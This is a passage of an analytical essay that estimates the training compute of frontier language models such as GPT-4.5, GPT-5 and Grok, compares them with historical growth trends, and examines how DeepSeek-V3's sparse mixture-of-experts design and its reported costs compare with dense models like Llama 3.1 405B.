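Epoch AI estimates GPT-4.5's training compute at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, three times its estimate for GPT-4, but labels the figure low-precision. Other estimates are around ten times GPT-4's compute or higher.

Some of the evidence for a tenfold increase is weak. *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big* suggests that OpenAI used possibly ten times more computation for GPT-4.5 than for GPT-4o, but infers this from OpenAI's remark that every new order of magnitude of compute brings novel capabilities. OpenAI didn't say in that remark which model it was comparing with.

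The hardware is better evidence, and much of it comes from Epoch AI as well. In an analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, probably between May and September 2024. The estimate of the cluster's size draws on satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona. An H100 peaks at about 1,000 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit format. At 40% utilisation, the two ends of the ranges give:

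40,000 × 90 days × 86,400 seconds × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP

100,000 × 165 days × 86,400 seconds × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 5.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The low and high estimates are 6 and 27 times GPT-4's compute, with a geometric mean of 13. The true range is probably narrower, because the low estimate combines the smallest cluster with the shortest run and the high estimate combines the largest cluster with the longest run.

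Epoch AI's benchmark-based figure of 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP is hard to reconcile with these ranges for cluster size and training duration. Even the smallest cluster and the shortest run would reach that figure at only 21% utilisation, and values in the middle of both ranges would reach it at about 10%. Epoch AI says it has more evidence about GPT-4.5's cluster and training duration than about its FLOP.

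Cost figures support the same conclusion. Epoch AI assumes that pretraining GPT-4.5 cost about $200 million to illustrate an argument about GPT-5, but says in a note that the real cost was probably a little below the $500 million it gives for Grok 4. At $2 per chip-hour and 40% utilisation, $200 million buys 7 times GPT-4's compute and $500 million buys 17 times.

Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, has said that the GPT-4.5 training run needed more compute than any one cluster had available, so OpenAI trained the model across several clusters. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on the model, quotes his remark and compares the model's prices with GPT-4o's. OpenAI charged 15 times as much for input tokens and 10 times as much for output tokens. The higher prices suggest that GPT-4.5 has many more active parameters, but they don't show how many tokens OpenAI trained it on.

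Nesov estimates 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, assuming OpenAI used 100,000 H100s for three months. The estimate doubles to 6 × 10²⁶ if OpenAI trained in an 8-bit format, as it hinted in its launch video, because an H100 does twice as many operations per second in 8 bits as in 16. Epoch AI counts 8-bit and 16-bit operations equally, so a developer can double a run's recorded compute by switching formats, without more chips or time.

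It is unclear why the benchmark method gives such a low estimate for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI declined to use the method for Gemini 2.0 Pro, which Google released in the same month as GPT-4.5, because training had become more efficient since the reference models and the estimate would probably be too high. The same bias would make the gap for GPT-4.5 even harder to explain. OpenAI's run may have turned compute into benchmark scores less efficiently than the smaller reference runs did. The curves also flatten near the top, where a small difference in score corresponds to a large difference in compute.

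Tenfold is therefore a better working figure than threefold. Epoch AI names Grok 3 as the first model in its data above 10²⁶ FLOP. But if the hardware evidence is right, OpenAI passed that level with a run that ended around September 2024, several months before xAI released Grok 3.

### What the clusters of 2023 and 2024 allowed

Nesov also used cluster size to estimate the most compute that models released before GPT-4.5 could have been trained with. At the end of 2024, he argued that until that year there was probably no training cluster larger than about 30,000 H100s. Running such a cluster for four months at 40% utilisation gives 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which he rounds to 10²⁶. He took GPT-4 as the lower bound and concluded that the models deployed in 2023 and 2024 took between 2 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, at most five times GPT-4's compute.

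The upper end is the compute the chips could have delivered, and a developer may not have used all of it on one model. Nesov thinks OpenAI came close to using all of it on GPT-4o. Renting 32,000 H100s for three months at $2 an hour each costs about $140 million, which he considers a reasonable price for a flagship model. He infers from GPT-4o's price that it has about 100 billion active parameters, so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would require around 170 trillion tokens. He suggests OpenAI could have reached that by repeating 30 trillion tokens about five times.

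A commenter found Nesov's estimate for GPT-4o implausible because it would mean training on about ten times as many tokens per parameter as is compute-optimal. Better post-training could explain the model's quality more simply. OpenAI was also short of chips, so an hour on a large cluster was worth more to it than the market price. The commenter warned against inferring a model's compute from the budget its developer might have had. Epoch AI's range for GPT-4o, 1 × 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, fits the commenter's view better than Nesov's. But nobody outside OpenAI has direct evidence of which cluster trained GPT-4o or for how long, and the compute could have been anywhere from half of GPT-4's to five times as much.

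The same uncertainty applies to OpenAI's early reasoning models. Epoch AI presumes that OpenAI built o1 and the December 2024 preview of o3 on GPT-4o, and that each used 1% to 30% more total training compute than GPT-4o.

### Comparing the runs with the earlier trend

To say that growth stopped or slowed, we need to know what would have happened if it had continued. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, says that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold per year since 2020. The 90% confidence interval is four to sixfold. Starting from GPT-4's 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, two years of fivefold growth lead to

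2.1 × 10²⁵ × 5² = 5.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP

in March 2025. Fourfold growth leads to 3.4 × 10²⁶ and sixfold growth to 7.6 × 10²⁶.

GPT-4 is a fair starting point for this calculation because it was not far ahead of the trend. Training GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, took about 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020, and training compute grew about 4.5-fold per year from there to GPT-4.

| Date | Fivefold yearly growth from GPT-4 (FLOP) | Largest known run in a released model | A leading model on sale |
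|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 1.4 × 10²⁶ | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 5.0 × 10²⁵ | GPT-4o, 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| March 2025 | 5.3 × 10²⁶ | Grok 3, 4.6 × 10²⁶ | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 3.4 × 10²⁵ |
| August 2025 | 1.0 × 10²⁷ | Grok 4, 5 × 10²⁶ | GPT-5, less than GPT-4.5 |
| November 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁷ | Grok 4, 5 × 10²⁶ | Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, 1.7–3.2 × 10²⁶ (Nesov) |

Grok 3 was almost exactly on the trend of fivefold growth per year. It came out 23 months after GPT-4, when that trend would have reached 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the same as Epoch AI's estimate of Grok 3's training compute. The match is less impressive because the trend was partly fitted to these models. But in 2024, before Grok 3 existed, Epoch AI recommended expecting growth of four to five times per year, and Grok 3 was at the top of that range.

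Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released the same month as Grok 3, used about a fifteenth of the compute that the trend implies for March 2025. GPT-4o was already below the trend when it was released, by a factor of 3.6 if Epoch AI's estimate is right, but only 1.4 if Nesov is right that training it took 10²⁶ FLOP.

The claim that no run used much more compute than GPT-4's is therefore false for early 2025, even if "much more" means tenfold. On a strict reading, Grok 3 is also a counterexample to the narrower claim that no widely deployed model used much more, because xAI put it in a product that anyone could use. But people who repeat that claim usually mean the most popular or most capable models, and among those the increase over GPT-4 was probably less than fivefold until 2025.

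Measuring from release dates may also overstate how fast compute grew. OpenAI reportedly finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before releasing it, and GPT-4.5's run probably ended 25 months later, in September 2024. If training compute increased 6- to 27-fold between those runs, it grew 2.3- to 4.9-fold per year, or 3.4-fold at the 13-fold midpoint. The compute used in OpenAI's largest run grew a great deal, though probably more slowly than the long-term trend.

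### Why the largest runs fell behind in 2025

Grok 4's estimated compute is about 9% higher than Grok 3's, a difference well within the error of either estimate. As of November 2025, the largest known run had used a third of the compute that fivefold growth would have produced.

The shortage was not mainly one of computing power at a single site. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculates that the largest site in December 2025 could have completed more than 20 runs of GPT-4's size each month. A three-month training run using the whole site would total about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, close to the trend.

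But labs had other uses for their chips. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need at least 200,000 of them and probably more. Such a run would take almost five months on 200,000 H100s at 40% utilisation in the 16-bit format. Josh You said it "would be pretty irresponsible" to use around half the company's chips for three months, because OpenAI also had to serve its users and run experiments. He did not expect a new run of that size until 2027. Transformer mentions suggestions that xAI had already completed one, but considers them dubious.

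Earlier growth also relied on changes that a lab can't repeat indefinitely. Epoch AI broke down a slightly slower trend, 4.2-fold per year, and found that the number of chips in a run grew 1.7-fold per year, their speed 1.4-fold and the length of the run 1.5-fold. If run length kept growing at that rate for two years, a run would go from GPT-4's length of about 95 days to 222 days, but OpenAI probably trained GPT-4.5 for 90 to 165 days.

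A lab can also make its largest training run grow faster than its stock of chips by giving that run a larger share of them. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total compute, measured in dollars, was growing about 2.2-fold per year in 2025. If the largest run grows fivefold per year, its share of the total has to grow about 2.3-fold per year. A share of 10% would therefore become 52% after two years and exceed 100% the year after. Epoch AI accordingly expected fivefold annual growth in training runs to be possible for only one or two more years.

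### GPT-5

Epoch AI argues that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Its explanation starts with post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into a product.

Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times more compute for pretraining than for post-training. Epoch AI roughly estimates that reinforcement learning for reasoning then allowed a developer to cut pretraining compute tenfold and still get the same performance. In its example, a developer could match a model that took $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of older post-training by spending $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on the new kind of post-training. The saving varies between benchmarks, and the estimate is based on limited data.

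This explains how OpenAI could beat GPT-4.5 with a smaller run, but not why it didn't apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. According to Epoch AI, post-training on that scale takes many experiments and good training tasks, both of which take time to prepare. Experiments on a larger model also need more compute because the model has to generate so many answers. OpenAI was under pressure to release something soon, since Anthropic's models were better at coding and people had been expecting a GPT-5 since 2023. Epoch AI thinks lower serving costs may also have contributed but doubts they were decisive, because OpenAI could have distilled a large model into a cheaper one.

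OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development still rose, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. The 2024 figure combines a reported $3 billion for training with an estimated $2 billion for research. Epoch AI based the research estimate on a reported $1 billion charge spread over several years, which it assumed to be two. It also found that AI chips delivered about 49% more performance per dollar each year. If OpenAI's compute per dollar improved at that rate, its research and development compute grew about 2.7-fold in a year, while the compute used to train its flagship model fell.

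Final training runs were a small part of that budget. At Epoch AI's estimated prices of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, GPT-4.5's final run cost between $130 million and $1.2 billion, or 3% to 24% of the 2024 total. The rest went into experiments, other models and runs that did not lead to a release, so the size of any one model can't be inferred from research spending.

No one has published a reliable figure for GPT-5's pretraining compute. If GPT-5 used a tenth as much as GPT-4.5, as in Epoch AI's example, the hardware estimates for GPT-4.5 imply 1.2 × 10²⁵ to 5.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly 0.6 to 2.7 times GPT-4. Nesov has suggested that OpenAI might have built GPT-5 on the same pretraining run as o3 or even GPT-4o. In another comment, he considers a GPT-5 with 250 billion active parameters and 300 trillion training tokens, which would take 4.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, though he calls that many tokens unlikely.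 The lowest and highest of these figures differ by a factor of almost 40, so GPT-5 is good evidence that OpenAI changed its priorities, but not enough to estimate reliably how far pretraining compute fell.

### Did growth resume?

Epoch AI expected the dip to be temporary. Post-training compute was growing much faster than pretraining compute, by one estimate as much as tenfold every four months. At that pace, if it started at 1% of pretraining compute, it would catch up in eight months. Further progress would then require more total compute, and Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

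According to Nesov, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both released in November 2025, were the first models since GPT-4 that credibly used more pretraining to become more capable rather than cheaper to run, and that also had up-to-date reinforcement learning. He estimates that each took 8 to 15 times GPT-4's pretraining compute, because their developers probably trained them on clusters of the size available in 2024. That would be 1.7 × 10²⁶ to 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

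Neither Anthropic nor Google has confirmed this, and Anthropic's growth may have started earlier. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that Claude Opus 4, released six months before Opus 4.5, used seven times GPT-4's training compute, though the low end of its range is 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Anthropic also told Interconnects in early 2025 that its future models would be much bigger than Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

If Nesov's estimate is right, the training compute of the leading deployed models grew by a factor of 8 to 15 between GPT-4 and late 2025, or an average of 2.2 to 2.8 times per year. The earlier trend of fivefold growth per year would have multiplied it by 73. So pretraining did grow, but more slowly than before, at about the rate of OpenAI's total compute.

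Nesov's figure for 2026, 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, is about 60 times GPT-4's compute. He assumes that a leading lab pretrains for three months on the equivalent of 200,000 H100s in the 8-bit format. He considers roughly this amount reasonable for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which came out in April 2026. If the model used that much, training compute would have grown an average of 3.8-fold per year since GPT-4. In the 16-bit format, the same chips would do half as many operations in that time, which would lower the average to about threefold.

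He is less consistent about OpenAI. He first gave a similar figure for Spud, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later confirmed was GPT-5.5. Elsewhere he argues that GPT-5.5 is probably about as large as GPT-4.5 and might come from the same pretraining run. In that case, OpenAI's pretraining compute would not have grown between the two models. Epoch AI still names Grok 4 as the largest known training run in its summary of findings, but developers now disclose so little that it could easily have missed a larger one.

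## What did DeepSeek-V3 take to train, compared with dense models?

DeepSeek published DeepSeek-V3's parameter counts, training tokens and chip-hours, so readers can estimate its training compute from those figures instead of from prices or benchmark scores. It came out five months after Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model that Meta documented in similar detail and trained on slightly more tokens. Comparing the two shows how much arithmetic a sparse design can avoid at this scale, although they also differ in data and training methods.

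### What each part of the design saves

The table groups DeepSeek-V3's main features by whether they change the amount of arithmetic in training, the cost of each operation, or the cost of serving the finished model.

| Feature | FLOP in training | Cost per FLOP in training | Cost of serving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many small experts | Far lower than for a dense model with as many parameters | Higher, because tokens travel between chips | Lower than for that dense model |
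| Balanced use of experts | No change | Lower, because fewer chips sit idle | Lower |
| Compressed attention memory | Little change | Little change | Lower |
| 8-bit arithmetic | No change | Lower | Lower |
| Multi-token prediction | About 4% higher | No change | Lower |

DeepSeek uses many small experts because they give the router more choice. Mixtral's router picks 2 of 8 experts, which allows 28 combinations. DeepSeek-V3's picks 8 of 256, which allows about 4 × 10¹⁴. The shared expert, which runs for every token, can learn what is useful for most tokens, so the others don't each have to learn it. A dense model with 671 billion parameters would take 18 times as much arithmetic as DeepSeek-V3 to train on the same text. At the same utilisation, DeepSeek's cluster would have needed 2.7 years instead of 54 days.

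The usual penalty for uneven use of experts makes a model worse if it is too strong, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*. DeepSeek instead gives each expert a bias, a number added to the expert's score when the router picks the top eight. After each training step, DeepSeek slightly lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises the bias of underused ones. Suppose experts A and B score 0.60 and 0.55 for a token and compete for the last place. If A has been overloaded and its bias has fallen to −0.08, the router picks B. The layer still weights B's output by the original score of 0.55, so the bias affects only which experts run. DeepSeek also kept a small loss penalty against extreme imbalance within a single sequence.

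For attention, the model caches a compressed version of each token's keys and values. In each of the 61 layers, this is a list of 512 numbers, plus 64 that carry the token's position. At 2 bytes per number, the cache for one token takes

61 × (512 + 64) × 2 = 70,272 bytes,

which is the 70 KB that Zhao and colleagues report. Full keys and values for all 128 attention heads would take about 57 times as much memory.

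DeepSeek ran most of the large matrix multiplications in the faster 8-bit format. In trials on two smaller models, the loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss from 16-bit training.

Multi-token prediction adds a small module that learns to predict the token after the next one. Based on the layer sizes that Zhang and Su give, it adds about 4% to the training compute. After training, the module can guess an extra token for the main model to check, which makes generation about 1.8 times as fast. The module has about 11.5 billion parameters of its own, or about 14 billion counting the token tables it shares with the main model. Some descriptions add the 14 billion to the total, which is why the software developer Simon Willison lists DeepSeek-V3 at 685 billion parameters.

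### Training compute and chip-hours

DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the usual formula gives

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Llama 3.1 405B was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens using 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is 11.5 times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3 used. The paper describes 405 billion parameters as roughly the compute-optimal size for Llama's training budget. The table adds GPT-4, using the leaked figures.

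| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4 (leaked) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 405 billion | 1.8 trillion |
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 405 billion | 277 billion |
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | 15.6 trillion | 13 trillion |
| Tokens per active parameter | 400 | 39 | 47 |
| Training compute | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Chip-hours | 2.66 million (H800) | 30.8 million (H100) | 54–60 million (A100) |
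| Utilisation of the 16-bit peak | 35% | 35% | 32–36% |

DeepSeek-V3 exceeded GPT-4 only in training tokens. Its training compute was about 15% of GPT-4's, and a third of the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

The H800 is a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, with slower connections between chips but the same peak of 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. DeepSeek's pretraining took 2.664 million H800-hours, which gives a utilisation of

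3.29 × 10²⁴ / (2.664 million × 3,600 seconds × 989 trillion) = 0.35.

Measured against the chip's 8-bit peak, which is twice as high, it was only 17%.

Willison's chip-hours for Llama 3.1 405B also work out at 35% utilisation. DeepSeek therefore got about as much useful arithmetic from each chip-hour as Meta did, even though Meta trained in 16 bits and DeepSeek had a faster 8-bit format available. The 8-bit format probably only made up for the time lost in moving tokens between experts over slow connections. Llama took 11.6 times as many chip-hours and 11.5 times as many FLOP, so practically all of DeepSeek's saving in chip-hours came from doing less arithmetic. Meta's total may include some work after pretraining, in which case its utilisation was higher than 35% and DeepSeek got less arithmetic from each chip-hour than Meta did.

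Zhao and colleagues counted the training arithmetic more fully, for sequences of 4,096 tokens. They give 250 billion FLOP per token for DeepSeek-V3, 394 billion for the dense Qwen 72B and 2,448 billion for Llama 3.1 405B. The DeepSeek-V3 figure is 13% higher than 6 × 37 billion, roughly what we would expect from adding attention's comparisons between tokens. The Llama figure is less than 1% higher than 6 × 405 billion, because those comparisons are a small part of a dense model's arithmetic. By this fuller count, Llama takes 9.8 times as much compute per token as DeepSeek-V3, rather than 10.9 times.

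DeepSeek's small cluster attracted as much attention as the compute. It had 2,048 chips, and Willison quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy as saying that this level of capability was supposed to require closer to 16,000.

### How good was the result?

DeepSeek tested its base model and several others with the same in-house software. To compare text prediction, it measured each model's loss on the Pile, a large public collection of mostly English text, in bits per byte. Dividing the total loss by the length of the text in bytes allows a fair comparison between models with different tokenizers. The table includes Qwen2.5 72B, a dense model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

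| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pile, bits per byte (lower is better) | 0.548 | 0.542 | 0.638 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 87.1 | 84.4 | 85.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version) | 64.4 | 52.8 | 58.3 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 61.6 | 49.0 | 54.4 |
| HumanEval (short programming tasks) | 65.2 | 54.9 | 53.0 |
| C-Eval (exams in Chinese) | 90.1 | 72.5 | 89.2 |
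| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 82.9 | 82.7 | 71.9 |
| RACE-High (reading comprehension) | 51.3 | 56.8 | 50.3 |

Llama predicts the Pile about 1% better. DeepSeek-V3 is well ahead in mathematics, programming and Chinese, and the two are level on general knowledge.

A model's loss on one collection of text may be a poor guide to its benchmark scores. Qwen is much worse than Llama at predicting the Pile, yet it beats Llama on MMLU, MMLU-Pro, MATH and C-Eval. The developers' choice of training text probably explains most of this mismatch.

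### How much of the saving comes from sparsity?

The DeepMind formula gives a rough idea of how much sparsity could contribute. It predicts a loss of 1.88 for a dense model with 37 billion parameters trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which is what we would expect from DeepSeek-V3 if its inactive parameters contributed nothing. If they contributed as much as the parameters of a dense model, the predicted loss would be 1.81. The prediction for Llama 3.1 405B is 1.82. Sparsity could therefore explain nearly all of DeepSeek-V3's performance on text, but only if almost every inactive parameter contributed as much as a parameter in a dense model.

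The Pile result suggests that they counted for less. If DeepSeek-V3's loss is 1.1% above Llama's on the formula's scale too, it is about 1.84, the loss of a dense model with roughly 150 billion parameters trained on the same tokens. The 11.5-fold difference in compute then has three parts:

- a factor of 4.0, because DeepSeek-V3 predicts text as well as a dense model with four times its active parameters
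- a factor of 2.8, because Llama is larger still, which buys it the last 1% of loss
- a factor of 1.05, because Llama trained on slightly more tokens.

The fourfold saving is only a rough upper limit on what sparsity contributed, because it also includes any gain from better data or methods, and because the formula comes from much smaller models trained on different text.

DeepSeek's own experiments show that other changes mattered. The technical report describes tests with a 229-billion-parameter MoE model in which the training data stayed the same:

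- Replacing the balancing penalty with the bias method lowered the Pile loss from 0.656 to 0.652 bits per byte and raised the HumanEval score from 40.2 to 46.3.
- Adding multi-token prediction hardly changed the Pile loss, which went from 0.658 to 0.657, but raised HumanEval from 44.5 to 53.7.

The second gain is almost as large as DeepSeek-V3's lead over Llama on HumanEval. The test has only 164 problems, so some of the gain may be chance, but changing the training objective can shift benchmark scores with no change in sparsity and almost none in loss.

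The training text differs as well. Meta's mix was about 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% other languages. DeepSeek used a larger share of mathematics and code than in its previous model, but did not publish the proportions. Meta found that a small amount of well-chosen text can have a large effect on a smaller model. When it ended the training of its 8-billion-parameter Llama with practice problems from two mathematics benchmarks, scores rose by 24.0% on the easier benchmark and 6.4% on the harder one, but the same treatment did almost nothing for the 405-billion-parameter model.

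I would therefore judge sparsity by the Pile result rather than the benchmark scores. DeepSeek-V3 came within about 1% of Llama's loss with a little under a tenth of the compute, and its large leads in mathematics and code probably come more from data and training methods than from sparsity.

### What the $5.576 million covers

DeepSeek's technical report multiplies chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per hour:

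| Stage | H800-hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extension to longer contexts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek says the chips were in its own cluster, so the rental price is hypothetical. At Epoch AI's range of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, the total would be between $4.2 million and $8.4 million.

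The technical report says that the total excludes earlier research and trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data. The total also excludes salaries and the training of a model in DeepSeek's R1 series, from which DeepSeek transferred reasoning skills to V3 in post-training. The 5,000 chip-hours counted for post-training amount to less than two and a half hours on the full cluster, far too little to have trained that model as well.

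The figure is still useful for comparing final training runs. Llama 3.1 405B would cost $62 million at the same hourly price, and the leaked estimate for GPT-4 was $63 million at $1 per hour for older chips. Comparing the figure with a whole company's spending is misleading. Willison concluded that someone could now train a frontier-class model for less than $6 million, which is true only for a developer who already has the chips and has paid for the experiments. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* says that the numbers in circulation "are not yet true", and a later note explains that this criticism was aimed at the public reaction, since DeepSeek had stated the exclusions itself.

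The best-known outside estimate is much higher. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates* puts the company's total spending on servers at about $1.6 billion, plus $944 million to operate them. SemiAnalysis believes DeepSeek had access to about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s and had ordered many of the weaker H20s. heise online's *DeepSeek* compares this estimate with the $5.6 million and concludes that the smaller figure is probably only a small part of the total bill.

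The $1.6 billion covers more than DeepSeek-V3, because DeepSeek shares the chips with High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind it, and the two companies use them for trading, research and serving models as well as training. The estimate also depends on chip counts that DeepSeek has not confirmed. If SemiAnalysis is right about the 20,000 chips, they could deliver 175 million chip-hours a year, and V3's officially reported training took 1.6% of that. The rest could have gone to the experiments that the $5.576 million leaves out, but nobody outside DeepSeek knows how much those experiments used.

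### Was DeepSeek-V3 ahead of the cost trend?

In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that DeepSeek-V3 was roughly what industry observers should have expected, in a calculation quoted in DatacenterDynamics' *Anthropic CEO downplays DeepSeek models, calls for more chip sanctions*. He says the cost of training a model of a given ability falls about fourfold per year, so a model as good as GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet should by then have cost three to four times less to train. He judges DeepSeek-V3 to be worse than those models by a factor of about 2 "on the scaling curve", meaning that a model of its quality would have needed only half the compute. Multiplying the two factors gives a cost about eight times lower, which he calls "on trend".

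Amodei runs a competitor and was arguing in the same essay for stricter export controls, so his numbers need checking. His comparison with Sonnet holds up fairly well. He said that Sonnet cost "a few $10M's", in a passage that a commenter quotes under *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*. If that means $20 million to $50 million, Sonnet cost 3.6 to 9 times as much as DeepSeek-V3's final run. According to Kowatek's *Anthropic’s CEO says DeepSeek shows US export rules are working*, he also said that Sonnet's training had ended 9 to 12 months earlier. At a fourfold improvement per year, costs would have fallen by a factor of 2.8 to 4 over that period, or 5.7 to 8 after the adjustment for quality. Epoch AI's estimate of Sonnet's compute is about 11 times DeepSeek-V3's, but it is based on benchmark scores and could easily be off by a factor of 2.

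The adjustment for quality is harder to defend. DeepSeek's technical report compares the finished DeepSeek-V3 with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Sonnet is ahead on graduate-level science questions (65.0 to 59.1) and on fixing real software (50.8 to 42.0), but far behind on the AIME, a mathematics competition exam (16.0 to 39.2). No single number describes that difference, and part of DeepSeek-V3's lead in mathematics may come from the reasoning model used in its post-training. Without the adjustment, the trend predicts a saving of 2.8 to 4 times, and DeepSeek-V3 is either on the trend or somewhat ahead of it.

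The answer changes with the reference model:

| Reference model | Months before DeepSeek-V3 | Saving expected at fourfold per year | Actual saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9–12 | 2.8–4 times | 3.6–9 times (dollars) |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 5 | 1.8 times | 11.5 times (FLOP) |
| GPT-4 | 27–28 | 23–25 times | 6.6 times (FLOP) |

DeepSeek-V3 came out five months after Llama, but it reduced training compute by as much as the trend would in 21 months. Its 6.6-fold saving over GPT-4 looks smaller than the trend would predict, but DeepSeek-V3 was probably the better model, so the saving at equal quality was probably larger.

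These results are consistent if Llama was an inefficient model for its date. Meta had chosen a standard dense design, while OpenAI had reportedly used a sparse one two years earlier. In that case, DeepSeek-V3 was a large advance over the best open dense model but a much smaller one over what the leading closed labs could already do. This supports Amodei's conclusion, but the comparison with closed models depends on his own account of what Sonnet cost.

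### DeepSeek's later runs

DeepSeek later trained larger models, but its training compute has grown slowly. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) give the parameter and token counts below, and the compute follows from 6ND.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Sparsity ratio | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 18 | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
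| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 22 | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 552 billion | 16 billion | 35 | 45 trillion | 4.3 × 10²⁴ |

V4-Pro has almost as many total parameters as the leaked figure for GPT-4, but took less than half as much compute to train. It used three times as much compute as V3, which came roughly a year and a half earlier. Fivefold annual growth would have multiplied compute by 11 over that period. V4-Pro's 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP is 3% below the EU threshold, but the formula leaves out all post-training and attention's comparisons between tokens, so the total is probably above the threshold.

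Training also became less smooth with V4. Meta had chosen a dense design for Llama 3 to maximise stability, and V3 seemed to show that this precaution was unnecessary, because DeepSeek never had to return to an earlier checkpoint. During V4's training, however, the loss repeatedly jumped. DeepSeek's engineers traced the jumps to extreme values in the expert layers, which the routing seemed to make worse. They capped those values and, whenever a jump occurred, temporarily ran the router on slightly older parameters, which added about 20% to the training time while it was active. Both measures worked, but *DeepSeek-V4* states that the reasons are not fully understood.

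V4-Flash is further evidence that sparsity explains only part of DeepSeek's efficiency. Its base model outperforms the V3.2 base model on most of DeepSeek's tests, with a similar sparsity ratio but about a third of the active parameters and fewer than half the total parameters. V3.2 has the same parameter counts as V3. DeepSeek credits better data, architecture and training methods, and V4-Flash also trained on more than twice as many tokens as V3. Total parameters still matter for recalling facts. On a test of short factual questions, V3.2 scored 28.3 and V4-Flash 30.1, while the larger V4-Pro scored 55.2.

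V4.1-Flash's parameter counts are harder to interpret. It uses 8 billion parameters for each prompt token it reads and 16 billion for each token it writes. The table assumes 16 billion for training, because the model has to predict every token of the text. The total of 552 billion excludes another 196 billion parameters in a lookup memory, of which each token uses only a few entries. Including this memory raises the total to 748 billion and the sparsity ratio to 47.

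*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that its base model took 45% of the compute of V4-Pro's and is about as good overall, and 5% to 10% better on DeepSeek's held-out tests. In its launch announcement, DeepSeek (2026) said it would phase out V4-Pro and, from 14 September 2026, send all requests for it to V4.1-Flash until a larger V4.1-Pro was ready. The training compute of DeepSeek's main model thus fell by more than half within months of the company's largest known run.

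## How much does a sparse design save per FLOP?

The comparison with Llama 3.1 suggested that sparsity reduced DeepSeek's training compute by at most about a factor of four, but the two models also differ in data and training methods. Scaling-law experiments isolate the effect of sparsity better, because researchers train many small models on the same text and vary little except their size and their experts. Here, the saving is the compute a dense model needs to reach a given loss divided by the compute an MoE model needs to reach the same loss.

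### An early disagreement about large models

The first large study was DeepMind's *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models* (Clark, de las Casas and colleagues, 2022), which covered 168 models in six sizes. Some were dense, and the rest had between 2 and 512 experts and one of three kinds of router. Experts helped at every size. With the best router, a model with 5 million active parameters and 128 experts matched a dense model with 55 million.

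However, the benefit shrank as models grew. According to the fitted law, 128 experts make a model with 1.3 billion active parameters as good as a dense model about 3.5 times as large. At GPT-4's reported 277 billion active parameters, the factor is 1.3, and at 937 billion it falls to 1, which means no benefit. If the law held in general, OpenAI would have gained little from making GPT-4 sparse.

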